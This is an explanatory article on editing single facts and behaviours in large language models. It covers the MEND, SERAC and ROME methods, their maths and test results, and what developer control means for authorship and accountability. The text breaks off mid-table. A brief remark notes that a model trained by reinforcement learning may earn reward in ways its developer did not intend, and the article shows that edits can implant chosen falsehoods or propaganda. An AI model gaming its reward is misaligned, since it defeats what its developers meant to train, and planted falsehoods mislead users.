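# Editing single behaviours in large language models: how much developers control, and what follows for authorship and accountability

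## What it means to edit one behaviour of a language model

A large language model is a program that produces text piece by piece, each time using the text so far to calculate what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Model editing attempts to change a model's response to one input and closely related inputs without changing its other responses. Computer scientists have worked on it since about 2020, mostly to correct facts that a model gets wrong or that have gone out of date.

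A chatbot might tell a user that the British prime minister is Keir Starmer. That was right until 20 July 2026, the date of *Keir Starmer's final speech as Prime Minister* (2026). Andy Burnham took office the same day, according to his government biography, *The Rt Hon Andy Burnham MP*. The developer would now want the model to answer "Andy Burnham" without changing in any other way.

Such requests are common because a model learns from text that stops at some date. According to Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the reliable knowledge of its model Claude Opus 5 ends with May 2026. The prime minister is also the field's standard example. In a Stanford University lecture, *Editing the Behaviors of Large Pre-trained Neural Networks*, Mitchell (2022) showed three earlier models answering "Theresa May". One of them, GPT-3, gave that answer in November 2021, more than two years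 after Boris Johnson replaced May.

### Why no line of code holds the answer

In ordinary software, a programmer could update the name of the prime minister by searching for "Starmer" and typing "Burnham" over it. A language model's answer depends on its weights, the numbers inside the model that training sets, and large models have billions of them. The code only specifies how to multiply and add long lists of numbers, and it would be the same if the model had learned that Burnham was prime minister. When someone asks who the prime minister is, the program turns the words into numbers, passes these through many layers of weights, and calculates a probability for everything that could come next. It answers "Starmer" because that name came out more probable than "Burnham". No single weight stores the fact, and the weights that helped to produce the answer also contribute to many others. Mitchell,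 Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, gave this spread as the reason why correcting one output is hard.

A language model gets its weights in stages. At each stage, the developer decides some things and the training procedure determines the rest. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the field, describes the usual sequence. Developers first collect text from across the internet, remove duplicates and harmful material, and choose the mix of topics and languages. They could, for instance, include or leave out news from July 2026.

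Next, in pretraining, the model receives billions or trillions of examples and predicts how each one continues. After each error, an algorithm shifts the weights slightly to make the right continuation more probable. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. The developer chooses the data, the network's design and the measure of error. The training procedure determines which patterns the network learns, where in the network they are stored, and how much more probable the words "prime minister of the UK" make one name than another. Starmer's name became the most probable because so much of the text put it next to the office, not because anyone at the company wrote down that he was prime minister.

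Fine-tuning trains the finished model further on a small, chosen set of examples, such as questions with good answers. The developer has much more control here, since people can read and rewrite every example. But the examples are meant to affect the model's answers to other questions, and training again determines how far their influence extends.

In reinforcement learning, the model rather than the developer writes the outputs used for training. Each output receives a score, called a reward, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The score may come from human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of the result. The developer chooses what to reward, but the model may learn to earn the reward in a way the developer did not intend. Anthropic wrote in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that the strategies a model learns in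 training "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

*International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that training a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so no developer will retrain one just to update a single fact, such as who is prime minister. Companies keep released models current with more fine-tuning and access to databases of recent facts. Model editing aims to make narrower changes more cheaply.

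### The definition of an edit, and four tests

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Large Language Models*, put the aim into a formula. In slightly simpler notation than theirs, write $M$ for the model before the edit and $M'$ for the model afterwards. The edit consists of a question $q$ (who is the prime minister?) and a new answer $a$ ("Andy Burnham"). Its scope $S$ is the set that contains $q$ and its equivalents. A perfect edit would give

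$$M'(x) = a \ \text{ for every input } x \text{ in } S, \qquad M'(x) = M(x) \ \text{ for every other input.}$$

Inside the scope the model gives the new answer. Outside it, the model does exactly what it did before.

Researchers check this with four tests. Mitchell and colleagues used the prime minister question to explain reliability, generality and locality in 2021, and Yao and colleagues added portability two years later. With today's names, the tests look like this:

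| Test | Question to the edited model | Result that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Who is the prime minister of the UK? | Andy Burnham |
| Generality | Who is the UK PM? | Andy Burnham |
| Locality | What team does Messi play for? | The same answer as before the edit, right or wrong |
| Portability | In what year did the UK's prime minister first enter Parliament? | 2001, the year for Burnham (for Starmer it was 2015) |

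Reliability and generality are accuracy scores, but locality has been measured in more than one way. Yao and colleagues counted how often the model's top answer stayed the same, whereas Mitchell and colleagues compared all the probabilities before and after the edit, which also detects shifts too small to change the answer.

An edited model can do very well on one test and fail another. Yao and colleagues took GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, and fine-tuned selected layers on one new fact at a time. On one standard set of facts, the model gave the new answer 99.9 percent of the time, and 97.5 percent when they reworded the question. Only 1 percent of the answers outside the edit's scope stayed the same. With a different method, which adds a neuron for each mistake, another model gave the new answer in 80 percent of cases but only 22 percent after rewording.

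Mitchell and colleagues put the trouble with fine-tuning on a single example down to overfitting: the weights fit that example so closely that the result carries over badly to everything else. In the lecture, Mitchell drew the extreme case, a model that answers "Boris Johnson" to both versions of the prime minister question and also when someone asks which club Messi plays for. That model would get full marks for reliability and generality. (MEND, the method that Mitchell and colleagues proposed, trains a small network to make cleaner changes.)

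Portability is the hardest of the four. Facts imply other facts, so a person who hears that Burnham is prime minister can infer much else. Yao and colleagues tried three kinds of follow-up. They replaced the subject with another name for it (Britain for the UK), reversed the relation (which office does Andy Burnham hold?), and asked questions that required another step of reasoning, like the one about entering Parliament. Among the methods that change weights, the best got 53 percent of the extra-step questions right on GPT-J, although it produced the edited answer itself more than 99 percent of the time. The gap remains in newer methods. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the weight-editing method AlphaEdit scored between 0.75 and 0.86 out of 1 for reliability, and between 0.10 and 0.16 for portability.

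An experiment at Anthropic suggests why. Researchers asked Claude for the capital of the state that contains Dallas and traced the computation inside the model. They found that the model first represented Texas and then went from Texas to Austin. When they swapped the internal representation of Texas for that of California, the answer changed to Sacramento. If an edit changes an intermediate step like this, the other answers that depend on that step should change too. An edit that only makes the word "Burnham" more probable after a certain question does not change those other answers, and the reliability score does not distinguish between the two kinds of edit.

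The definition is also difficult to apply, because somebody has to decide which inputs are within the scope. Mitchell's lecture includes hard cases near the boundary, such as "Who is the UK deputy PM?" and "Where is Boris Johnson the PM?", where Mitchell says edits fail in practice. The Burnham edit should also change the name of the Labour Party's leader, since the party elected Burnham on 16 July, but not the name of the prime minister in 2025. Editing this one answer cannot produce every consequence of the change. Burnham became the member for Makerfield only in June 2026, so a model whose knowledge ends in May cannot work out the prime minister's constituency.

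### Where a developer can intervene

Editing the weights is only one way to get "Burnham" onto the user's screen. From the weights outward, a developer has these options:

- In a weight edit, the developer calculates a change to selected weights that should replace the one answer.
- With further training, the developer fine-tunes the model on new examples or rewards new outputs, which usually moves a great many weights at once.
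- Steering strengthens or weakens something in the model's internal activity while it runs and leaves the weights alone, as in the swap of Texas for California.
- In the system prompt, the written instructions that come before every conversation, the developer can simply state who the prime minister is.
- An output filter is a separate program that blocks or replaces text after the model has produced it.

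Some editing methods fall between these places. SERAC, which Yao and colleagues also tested, keeps its edits in a separate memory and passes a question to a second model only if the question matches a stored edit.

Companies do use the system prompt to correct a single fact. Anthropic's public archive, *System Prompts*, shows that the February 2026 instructions for Claude Opus 4.6 included the sentence "Donald Trump is the current president of the United States". The programmer Simon Willison writes in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (2026) that the model would otherwise deny that Trump was president. Anthropic dropped the sentence in April, when it released a model with later training data. These prompts apply only to Anthropic's own apps, so a business that builds its product directly on the model gets the answer that the weights produce without the correction.

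### Three kinds of control

How much control developers have matters for authorship, meaning whether an output counts as the developer's own expression, and for accountability, meaning whether the developer must explain, correct or pay for what the model does. The authorship question lies behind the free speech dispute in the American case Garcia v. Character Technologies. There are at least three kinds of control, and a developer can have any of them without the others, but both sides in such disputes tend to argue as if there were only one.

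A developer can *set this output* when it can decide what the model answers to a particular question. Putting the sentence about Trump in the prompt is an attempt to do this, though it may not always work because models don't follow every instruction every time. The developer has to anticipate the question, and the rest of the model's behaviour doesn't change. For example, the sentence about Trump gives the model no information about the president of France.

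*Shaping the general tendency* means changing how a model deals with a whole class of questions, without choosing any one answer. For example, the prompt for Claude Opus 5 has a rule that, on questions about current officeholders, the model should give the latest information it has, note that this may be outdated, and point the user to web search. Anthropic could write that rule without knowing who would be prime minister in November. Most of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning is control of this sort, and it works by changing how often a behaviour occurs. A developer may halve the number of confident wrong answers and still not know which ones remain.

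A developer may be able to *foresee this output* without having chosen it. Anyone who knew that a model's training data ended in May 2026 could have predicted that it would name Starmer in August. The denial about Trump was much harder to predict. Claude Opus 4.6's reliable knowledge ran to the end of May 2025, four months after the inauguration, so the model should have had the fact. Willison traces the denial to that cutoff combined with the model having learned that Trump falsely claimed to have won the 2020 election. Neither was harmful by itself. Anthropic could correct the answer in one sentence once it knew of the fault, but that is weak evidence that it could have foreseen it.

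The case for treating an output as the developer's own expression is strongest where the developer set the words and weaker where it only shaped a tendency. Accountability does not have to depend on this distinction, because people often have to answer for harm they could foresee and could have made less likely, even if they did not choose its exact form. A company can therefore truthfully say that it did not write a sentence and still owe something to the person the sentence harmed. Similarly, a low portability score supports a developer's claim that it could not cleanly change one fact in the weights, but it is a much weaker defence if the developer had a filter available or had received a complaint about that answer.

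## MEND: training a small network to change one answer

*Fast Model Editing at Scale*, which Mitchell and colleagues posted in 2021 and presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2022, introduced MEND (Model Editor Networks with Gradient Decomposition), a method that made it practical to edit large language models. Researchers could already change single answers in models with about a hundred million weights, but on models with billions of weights, the existing methods either ran out of memory or changed almost nothing. MEND worked on models with up to 11 billion weights. Those models are long out of date, so its scores are only of historical interest, but the idea is still in use and its failures show which part of the problem is hard.

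### Why fine-tuning on one example overfits

MEND starts from ordinary fine-tuning and tries to repair it. Suppose a developer fine-tunes the model on a single pair, the prime minister question $q$ and the new answer $a$ ("Andy Burnham"). The training procedure measures the error with a loss,

$$L = -\log p(a \mid q),$$

where $p(a \mid q)$ is the probability that the model assigns to the new answer. The loss is near zero when this probability is near one, and it grows as the probability falls. The procedure then calculates the gradient, which gives for every weight the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. It moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this until "Andy Burnham" is the most probable answer.

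This loss depends only on the model's answer to this one question. Many settings of the weights would make the model answer "Andy Burnham" here. Some would also make it give the right name when the user rewords the question. Others would make it give the name only after these exact words, and still others after almost any question that begins with "who". The loss can be equally low in all these cases, and the procedure stops at the first such setting it reaches. In pretraining, billions of other examples rule out most of the bad settings, but a single example can't.

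De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021), in *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, showed that fine-tuning a model to change one answer can fail to carry over to rewordings or can change other answers too. One of their models classified claims as true or false. By fine-tuning only its first layer, they could reverse any verdict they chose, but the model gave the new verdict on only 42 percent of rewordings. Fine-tuning all the layers raised that to 96 percent, but also changed 13 percent of its verdicts on other claims. In a model that answered questions, fine-tuning all the layers changed about a third of the other answers.

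Limiting how far the weights can move doesn't prevent side effects well, because a tiny change in the weights can alter many outputs. When De Cao and colleagues trained a version of their own editing method with such a limit, the edited models kept fewer than half of their other answers. When they limited the change in the model's outputs instead, the models kept about 98 percent. MEND also measures side effects in the outputs.

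### Editors that practise beforehand

If one example contains too little information about what should stay the same, an editor can get that information from training on thousands of other edits. Sinitsin, Plokhotnyuk and colleagues (2020), in *Editable Neural Networks*, made such edits part of training the model itself. Their procedure repeatedly makes a trial correction, checks whether it worked and whether other outputs changed, and adjusts the original weights so that the next correction will work better.

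They tried it on a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes. They forced 1,000 arbitrary new labels onto test images, one at a time, and after each edit measured how much the error rate on the whole test set had changed. The average change was 3.8 percentage points for a normally trained network and 1.4 points for the network trained with practice edits, whose error rate before any edit was no worse than the normal network's. But the developer has to retrain the whole model before knowing which edits it will need, and this may change some answers before anyone has asked for an edit. The retraining also takes so much memory that Mitchell and colleagues could not run it on their largest models.

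KnowledgeEditor, the method of De Cao and colleagues, does not change the model until there is something to edit. A separate network then takes the question, the old answer and the new one, and calculates how much to scale the gradient at each weight and what to add. On a question-answering model with 139 million weights, it made 95 percent of the requested changes and kept 99 percent of the other answers. When Mitchell and colleagues tested it on models with billions of weights, its success rate never rose above 4 percent. They suspected that mapping the words of an edit directly to changes in individual weights was too hard to learn.

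### How MEND calculates a weight change

MEND also trains a separate network, but gives it the gradient instead of the text. The gradient is already a usable estimate of which weights to change and in which direction, so the network only has to improve it. Because the gradient is so large, MEND uses a property of how a layer works to make it manageable.

A layer receives a list of numbers $u$, multiplies it by a matrix of weights $W$, and passes on the result $z = Wu$. Write $\delta$ for the list of rates at which the loss changes with each number in $z$. Ordinary training calculates $\delta$ anyway. The weight $W_{ij}$ connects input $j$ to output $i$. It affects no other output, and its effect on $z_i$ is proportional to $u_j$. By the chain rule,

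$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i}\,\frac{\partial z_i}{\partial W_{ij}} = \delta_i\,u_j, \qquad \text{or for the whole matrix} \qquad \nabla_W L = \delta u^{\top}.$$

$\delta u^{\top}$ is an outer product, a table in which each entry is one number from $\delta$ times one number from $u$. If $\delta = (3, -1)$ and $u = (2, 1)$, the table has the rows $(6, 3)$ and $(-2, -1)$. The two short lists are enough to rebuild the whole table.

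In a layer with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs, the gradient has 100 million entries, but $u$ and $\delta$ together have only 20,000. Mitchell and colleagues calculate that even a very simple editor that took in the full gradient would need $2d^3$ weights for a layer of width $d$. When $d$ is 10,000, that is two trillion weights, far more than the model being edited has.

To make an edit, MEND goes through these steps:

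1. The model processes the question and the new answer, and MEND records the list $u$ that enters each layer it is going to change.
2. The usual training calculation supplies $\delta$ for each of those layers. Up to this point, everything is the same as in fine-tuning.
3. A small network with one hidden layer takes in $u$ and $\delta$ and puts out two new lists of the same lengths, $\tilde u$ and $\tilde\delta$.
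4. MEND multiplies the new lists into a table and subtracts it from the old weights, scaled by a step size $\alpha$ that it has learned for that layer:

$$W' = W - \alpha\,\tilde\delta\,\tilde u^{\top}.$$

A question and its answer consist of several tokens, the words or parts of words that a model processes one at a time. Each token has its own $u$ and $\delta$. MEND transforms each pair separately and adds the resulting tables.

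A little algebra shows what such a change does to later questions. If some other input $x$ reaches the edited layer, the layer now produces

$$W'x = Wx - \alpha\,(\tilde u \cdot x)\,\tilde\delta.$$

The edit therefore always pushes the layer's output along the same line, $\tilde\delta$, by an amount that depends on how much $x$ overlaps with $\tilde u$. Fine-tuning's first step uses the original $u$, including the part that the edited question shares with every other question. MEND can learn to shrink this shared part, so that the edit barely affects a question about football but still affects a rewording of the edited question.

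The small network starts out returning $u$ and $\delta$ unchanged, so an untrained MEND takes a fine-tuning step. When Mitchell and colleagues started the network from random values instead, its success rate on a small text-generating model fell from 0.86 to 0.27. They also had to bring the inputs to a common scale, because the numbers in $u$ and $\delta$ can differ by several orders of magnitude. Without this scaling, the success rate on the same model was 0.02.

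### The training loss

Each training example for MEND contains an edit $(q, a)$, a rewording $q'$ of the question, and an unrelated input $x_{\text{loc}}$ that the researchers picked at random. MEND makes the edit using only $q$ and $a$. The loss then scores the edited model $M'$ on the other two inputs:

$$L_{\text{MEND}} = -\,c\,\log p_{M'}(a \mid q') \;+\; \mathrm{KL}\big(p_M(\cdot \mid x_{\text{loc}})\,\|\,p_{M'}(\cdot \mid x_{\text{loc}})\big), \qquad c = 0.1.$$

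The first term is small if the edited model gives the new answer to the reworded question. MEND makes the edit without access to the rewording, so it can't succeed by fitting the exact words of $q$.

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. For the possible answers $y$ to an input $x$, it is

$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_y p_M(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{p_M(y \mid x)}{p_{M'}(y \mid x)}.$$

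The divergence is zero if the edit leaves every probability unchanged. Suppose the original model, asked about Messi's club, gave one name a probability of 90 percent and another 10 percent, and the edit shifted these to 60 and 40. The model would still name the same club, but the divergence would be 0.23, so the shift would increase the loss. The constant $c$ sets the balance between the two terms.

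Training adjusts only the small network and leaves the model's weights unchanged. For a model with over ten billion weights, training took less than a day on a single graphics processor. The developer can then use the same network to make edits that were not in its training data, each in one step.

The new answers in the training data don't have to be true. One example changes the birthplace of the novelist Ursula K. Le Guin from Berkeley to Addis Ababa. MEND learns how to replace an answer, and its loss doesn't distinguish a correction from a falsehood, so when an edit works, the model gives whatever answer the developer chose.

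### What the tests found in 2021

Mitchell and colleagues tested MEND on four of the largest models then publicly available. Their main score, edit success, is the average accuracy on the edited input and its rewordings, so it combines reliability with generality. A perfect score is 1.

| Model | Weights | Plain fine-tuning | KnowledgeEditor | MEND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo | 2.7 billion | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.81 |
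| GPT-J | 6 billion | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.88 |
| T5-XL | 2.8 billion | 0.58 | 0.03 | 0.88 |
| T5-XXL | 11 billion | 0.87 | 0.04 | 0.89 |

MEND scored highest on every model, but on the largest, T5-XXL, it scored only 0.89 against 0.87 for plain fine-tuning. Neither method lowered that model's accuracy on other questions by as much as a tenth of a percentage point. According to the paper's abstract, MEND is the only approach that effectively edits models with more than ten billion weights. T5-XXL was the only model of that size tested, so the claim rests on that two-point difference. The results do support the claims that MEND was more consistent across models and that it needed one step where fine-tuning could take up to a hundred.

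The evidence for MEND is stronger on the GPT models. Editing GPT-J raised its perplexity on other text, a measure of how badly a model predicts what comes next, by 0.031 with MEND and by 0.125 with fine-tuning. Mitchell and colleagues warn that the T5 models' tiny losses of accuracy may be misleading. Those models may not have been fully trained to answer questions, in which case each edit also gave them a little useful training, which could have hidden some damage.

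The scores for the two families also measure different things. The T5 models answered short factual questions, and their rewordings came from machine-translating each question into another language and back. The GPT models had to continue a Wikipedia passage with ten particular tokens. Their "rewording" was the same passage with up to half of the text cut from the start, which is a much weaker test of generality.

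For short questions, even a cache did well. Mitchell and colleagues stored the model's average internal state for each edited question and returned the stored answer whenever a later question produced a similar state. On BART-base, a question-answering model with 139 million weights, the cache's edit success was above 0.99, slightly better than MEND's 0.98. But the results depended on the threshold for counting two states as similar. Doubling it reduced accuracy on other questions by 22 percentage points, and halving it reduced edit success to 0.70. On the Wikipedia passages, the cache failed completely.

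A developer who maintains a product will need more than one edit, and MEND can make many at once by adding their weight changes together. In the paper's table, edit success on BART-base was 0.98 for one edit, 0.89 for 25 and 0.67 for 125. The paper's text gives 96 percent for 25 edits, as does the table in another version. Based on the formula for $W'x$, success probably falls because each edit shifts the output for every input that overlaps with it, so with more edits, more of these shifts affect the wrong questions.

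All these tests used conditions that favour editing methods. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) found in *The Mirage of Model Editing* that MEND's reliability on one newer model dropped from 0.967 to 0.288 under more realistic conditions.

### The vice president of Mexico

Mitchell and colleagues also printed individual edits, including some that went wrong. A small T5 model believed that Enrique Peña Nieto was still president of Mexico, and MEND changed the answer to Andrés Manuel López Obrador. Asked for the vice president of Mexico, the edited model also answered "Andrés Manuel López Obrador". (Its earlier answer had been wrong too, but it was at least a different name.)

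The same thing happened in a larger model after MEND edited it to name Opel as the maker of the Astra. It still answered correctly when asked who made the Mustang and the Wrangler, but now credited Opel with the Volkswagen Golf and the Ford F-150. After an edit about who recorded *Thriller*, it attributed AC/DC's *Back in Black* to Michael Jackson. Edits could also fail to carry over to a rewording of the same question. After an edit about who designed the Burj Khalifa, the model gave the new answer when asked which firm was behind the design, but not when asked the clumsier "What firm did the Burj Khalifa?"

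Mitchell and colleagues trace the excess to the unrelated inputs in the training loss. They chose these at random, so very few were closely related to the edit. MEND's training therefore included many examples like keeping an answer about football unchanged while editing one about a president, but almost none like keeping the answer about the vice president unchanged. The accuracy tests also used a broad sample of other questions, so they could miss the same errors. A developer could see accuracy fall by less than a tenth of a point and not know that the model now also named Mexico's president as vice president.

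MEND gives a developer a good chance of setting one answer, but it also causes wrong answers to similar questions, and the standard scores don't identify them. The developer can foresee many of these errors and find them before users do by testing questions closely related to each edit. After an edit about a president, for example, an obvious test is to ask about the vice president.

The loss also explains why MEND does badly on portability. Liu, Durrett and Choi (2025) point out in *PropMEND* that MEND's training rewards an edit only for carrying over to rewordings. They tested MEND on a model with about a billion weights, using questions that follow from an edited fact. The edited model got 64.5 percent right when the answer appeared in the fact itself, but only 8.2 percent when it didn't, as with the birth year of a new prime minister. That was slightly less than the 9.2 percent the model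 got right without the edit.

Liu and colleagues then replaced the rewordings in the loss with follow-up questions, changed which layers the method edits, and reached 22.4 percent. That is a large gain, but putting the new fact in front of the question, without changing any weights, also gave 22.4 percent. The model often lacked the other fact needed to answer the question, which caused some of the remaining errors, so they built a second test around well-known people and places. On that test, their method scored 64 percent when the kinds of relation and the names were familiar from training, but 17.7 percent when both were new, so it had mostly learned to carry edits over to questions like those it was trained on.

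### SERAC: leaving the weights alone

In 2021, the five researchers who developed MEND based it on the gradient, which they described as "an information-rich starting point for editing". Eight months later, in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022), they called gradients "an impoverished signal" and proposed SERAC, which makes edits without using them.

Their reason was that a neural network may use different groups of weights for different inputs. The gradient for "Who is the UK PM?" identifies the weights that produced that answer. If the model handles "Where is Boris Johnson the PM?" largely with other weights, the gradient contains very little about them, even though the edit should change both answers. The two descriptions of the gradient are compatible, because it holds a lot of information about how to change this answer but not much about which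 other answers should change with it. A system that can read the words of the edit can get that second kind of information from them.

SERAC therefore stores each edit as text, in a memory outside the model, and uses two further networks. A scope classifier estimates the probability that a new input $x$ falls within the scope of each stored edit. Call the best match $e$ and its probability $\beta$. A counterfactual model $h$ reads an edit together with a question and answers as though the edit were true. The whole system gives

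$$M'(x) = \begin{cases} M(x) & \text{if } \beta < 0.5,\\ h(e, x) & \text{if } \beta \ge 0.5. \end{cases}$$

This has the same two cases as the definition of a perfect edit. When the classifier correctly identifies a question as unrelated to the edit, the original model answers it, so locality is exact. For questions inside the scope, $h$ can do more than repeat the stored answer. Given the edit "Who is the UK PM? Andy Burnham", it can answer "false" when asked whether it is true that Keir Starmer is the UK PM.

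With ten edits at once on a T5 model, SERAC scored 0.986 for edit success and changed about 1 percent of unrelated answers, while MEND scored 0.823 and changed 19 percent. The gap grew when the researchers added true-or-false questions, questions that reverse the edit, and unrelated questions that closely resemble it, with SERAC scoring 0.913 and MEND 0.478. At 75 simultaneous edits, MEND failed almost completely, while SERAC had hardly declined. SERAC keeps its edits in a list, so adding one doesn't disturb the others, and their order makes no difference.

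These results show that SERAC was the better editor, but they are weaker evidence that avoiding gradients made it better. A simple cache doesn't use gradients either, and it scored only 0.515 on the harder questions. When Mitchell and colleagues kept SERAC's memory and classifier but had the original model answer with the edit placed before the question, the score was 0.278. Much of SERAC's advantage must therefore come from its separate network, which has learned to answer using an edit.

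Deciding whether a question fell within an edit's scope remained the harder part. On the difficult questions that an edit should affect, the classifier was right 85.5 percent of the time, and the counterfactual model 98.7 percent. In a fact-checking test, the classifier correctly excluded only 71 percent of the claims that resembled an edit but lay outside its scope. SERAC also needs a set of example edits for training, its memory keeps growing, and the old answer is still in the weights, so anyone who runs the model without the memory will get the old answer.

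For questions of authorship, the memory has an advantage over a weight edit because it is a readable list of what the developer decided, and the developer can delete entries. But an entry doesn't necessarily determine the wording of the output. In one experiment, the researchers stored only a topic and an attitude, "vaccines" and "positive", for a small chat model whose replies about vaccines had been mostly hostile. Afterwards the model praised vaccines, and one reply began "i've been vaccinating my kids since they were little", a detail the researchers hadn't specified. They also warned that oppressive governments could require companies to edit chatbots in this way to produce propaganda on particular political or cultural topics.

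## ROME and MEMIT: changing a fact at the place where it seems to be stored

MEND learns from practice edits how to change the weights, so its users don't need to know where the model stores a fact. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) starts instead from the idea that each fact has an identifiable place in the model, and that a developer who finds that place can rewrite the fact there. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) proposed both the editing method and a way of finding the right layer. Most later weight-editing methods, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit, build on ROME. If the idea is right, a developer can control a single answer much more directly than by fine-tuning.

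### Causal tracing

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a list of numbers, called a state, for every token at every layer. In each layer, an attention part adds information from earlier tokens to a token's state, and a feed-forward part adds the result of processing that token separately. A prompt of ten tokens in a model with 40 layers therefore produces 400 states, and causal tracing measures how much each of them contributes to one answer.

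Suppose the prompt is "The Space Needle is in downtown" and the model correctly continues with "Seattle". The researchers then do the following:

1. They run the model normally and save all the states.
2. They run it again, but add random noise to the numbers that represent the words "Space Needle". The model now has little information about which building the sentence concerns, so "Seattle" becomes much less probable. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, print a similar example in which the probability fell from 0.923 to 0.001.
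3. They repeat the noisy run, but at one token and one layer they put back the state they saved in step 1. The rest of the calculation continues from there.
4. They do this for every token and every layer, and note which restorations bring "Seattle" back.

The effect of a state $h$ is the probability it recovers:

$$\text{effect}(h) = p(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noise, } h \text{ restored}) - p(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noise}).$$

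Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. On average, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points, and restoring a single state, at layer 15 and the last token of the subject's name (the end of "Needle"), could recover 8.7 of those points. States just before the answer also had large effects, as expected, because the model calculates the answer from them.

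At the end of the subject's name, most of the effect came from the feed-forward parts. Restoring only their contributions recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. When the researchers froze the feed-forward parts at their noisy values, restoring states in the lowest layers no longer helped. They concluded that when the model processes the end of a subject's name, feed-forward parts in the middle layers retrieve what it has learned about that subject, and attention later copies the result to where the model uses it.

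Tracing changes the model's internal states, which exist only while it runs. To edit a fact permanently, the researchers also needed to explain how the weights produce those states.

### A layer as a memory

The feed-forward part of a layer has two weight matrices. The first turns the token's state into a longer list of numbers, and a simple function then suppresses most of the negative ones. The second, $W$, turns this list into the output. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) compared this arrangement to a memory that looks up values by their keys. Each key responds to a pattern in the text, and its value favours the tokens that tend to follow that pattern.

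Meng and colleagues applied the comparison to the whole second matrix, $W$. Their key $k$ is the entire list that enters $W$, and their value is the output $Wk$. The key for the Space Needle identifies the building, and the value contains what the layer retrieves about it, such as its city.

One matrix can store many such pairs. Put all the existing keys side by side as the columns of a matrix $K$, and their values as the columns of $V$. ROME assumes that training has already made $WK$ as close to $V$ as possible. To store a new value $v$ for the key $k$, it looks for the matrix $W'$ that

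$$\text{minimises } \lVert W'K - V \rVert^2 \quad \text{while making} \quad W'k = v.$$

Since $W$ already fits the old pairs as well as it can, changing it by $\Delta$ adds $\lVert \Delta K \rVert^2$ to the squared error. The change that gives the right output for $k$ and adds the least error has an exact formula:

$$W' = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v - Wk}{(C^{-1}k)^{\top}k}.$$

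The symbols have these meanings:

- $W$ is the second feed-forward matrix of the chosen layer, and $W'$ is its replacement.
- $k$ is the key for the subject. ROME places the subject's name after about 50 short random texts, and averages the lists that enter $W$ at the last token of the name.
- $v$ is the new value. ROME finds it by gradient descent, searching for an output of this layer that makes the model give the new answer. A penalty discourages outputs that change how the model continues "The Space Needle is a". The weights stay fixed during this search.
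- $C$ is $KK^{\top}$, which measures how heavily the existing keys use each direction. Nobody can list all of a model's keys, so the researchers estimate $C$ from Wikipedia text. Multiplying by its inverse, $C^{-1}$, turns the change away from heavily used directions.
- $\Lambda$ is the correction $v - Wk$, scaled so that the output for $k$ comes out exactly right.
- $\top$ turns a column of numbers into a row, so the product is a table of the same size as $W$.

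In both MEND and ROME, the weight change is a column of numbers times a row of numbers. MEND uses a trained network to produce the column and row, whereas ROME calculates them on the assumption that the layer works as a memory.

### A worked example

Real keys have thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show what an edit does to other facts. Let $W$ and $C$ both be the identity matrix, which leaves every list unchanged. Let $k = (1, 0)$ and $v = (0, 1)$. The correction is $v - Wk = (-1, 1)$, and the denominator is 1, so

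$$W' = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

| Key | Output before the edit | Output after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited fact | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| (0, 1), at a right angle to it | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0.6, 0.8), partly in the same direction | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.4) |

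The edit works, and it leaves the key at a right angle alone. The third key overlaps with the edited one by 0.6, so its output moves by 0.6 times the correction, although nobody asked for that fact to change. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, derived the general rule. For any other key $k_j$, the output moves by

$$p\,(v - Wk), \qquad \text{where} \qquad p = \frac{(C^{-1}k)^{\top}k_j}{(C^{-1}k)^{\top}k}.$$

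In the example $p$ is 0.6. An edit has perfect locality in this layer only if $p$ is zero for every fact that should stay the same. Hu and colleagues measured $p$ in models from the GPT-2, GPT-J, Pythia and Llama families and found overlap in every layer of every model. For most pairs of facts $p$ was close to zero, but some pairs overlapped strongly. Larger models had less overlap. Hu and colleagues explain the overlap by suggesting that a model has to represent more facts than it has separate directions for.

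Locality therefore depends partly on how training arranged the facts, which the developer did not choose. But a developer with access to the weights can calculate $p$ before an edit, for any question it thinks of, and so predict some of the side effects. This calculation covers only the edited layer, and later layers may enlarge or cancel the shift.

Other facts about the same subject are harder to protect. ROME's key represents the Space Needle rather than the question of which city it is in, so a question about the tower's height can produce almost the same key. In that case $p$ is close to 1 and nearly the whole correction applies. The edit can then change the city without changing the height only if $v$ is well chosen, and the penalty on "The Space Needle is a" is a rough safeguard.

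### How well single edits worked

To catch the errors on related questions that the tests of MEND could miss, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements for researchers to edit into a model. Each comes with rewordings and with questions about similar subjects. If an edit moves Paris to another country, for instance, the model should still place Marseille in France. These are the results for 7,500 separate edits to GPT-2 XL, in percent:

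| Method | Reliability | Generality | Locality |
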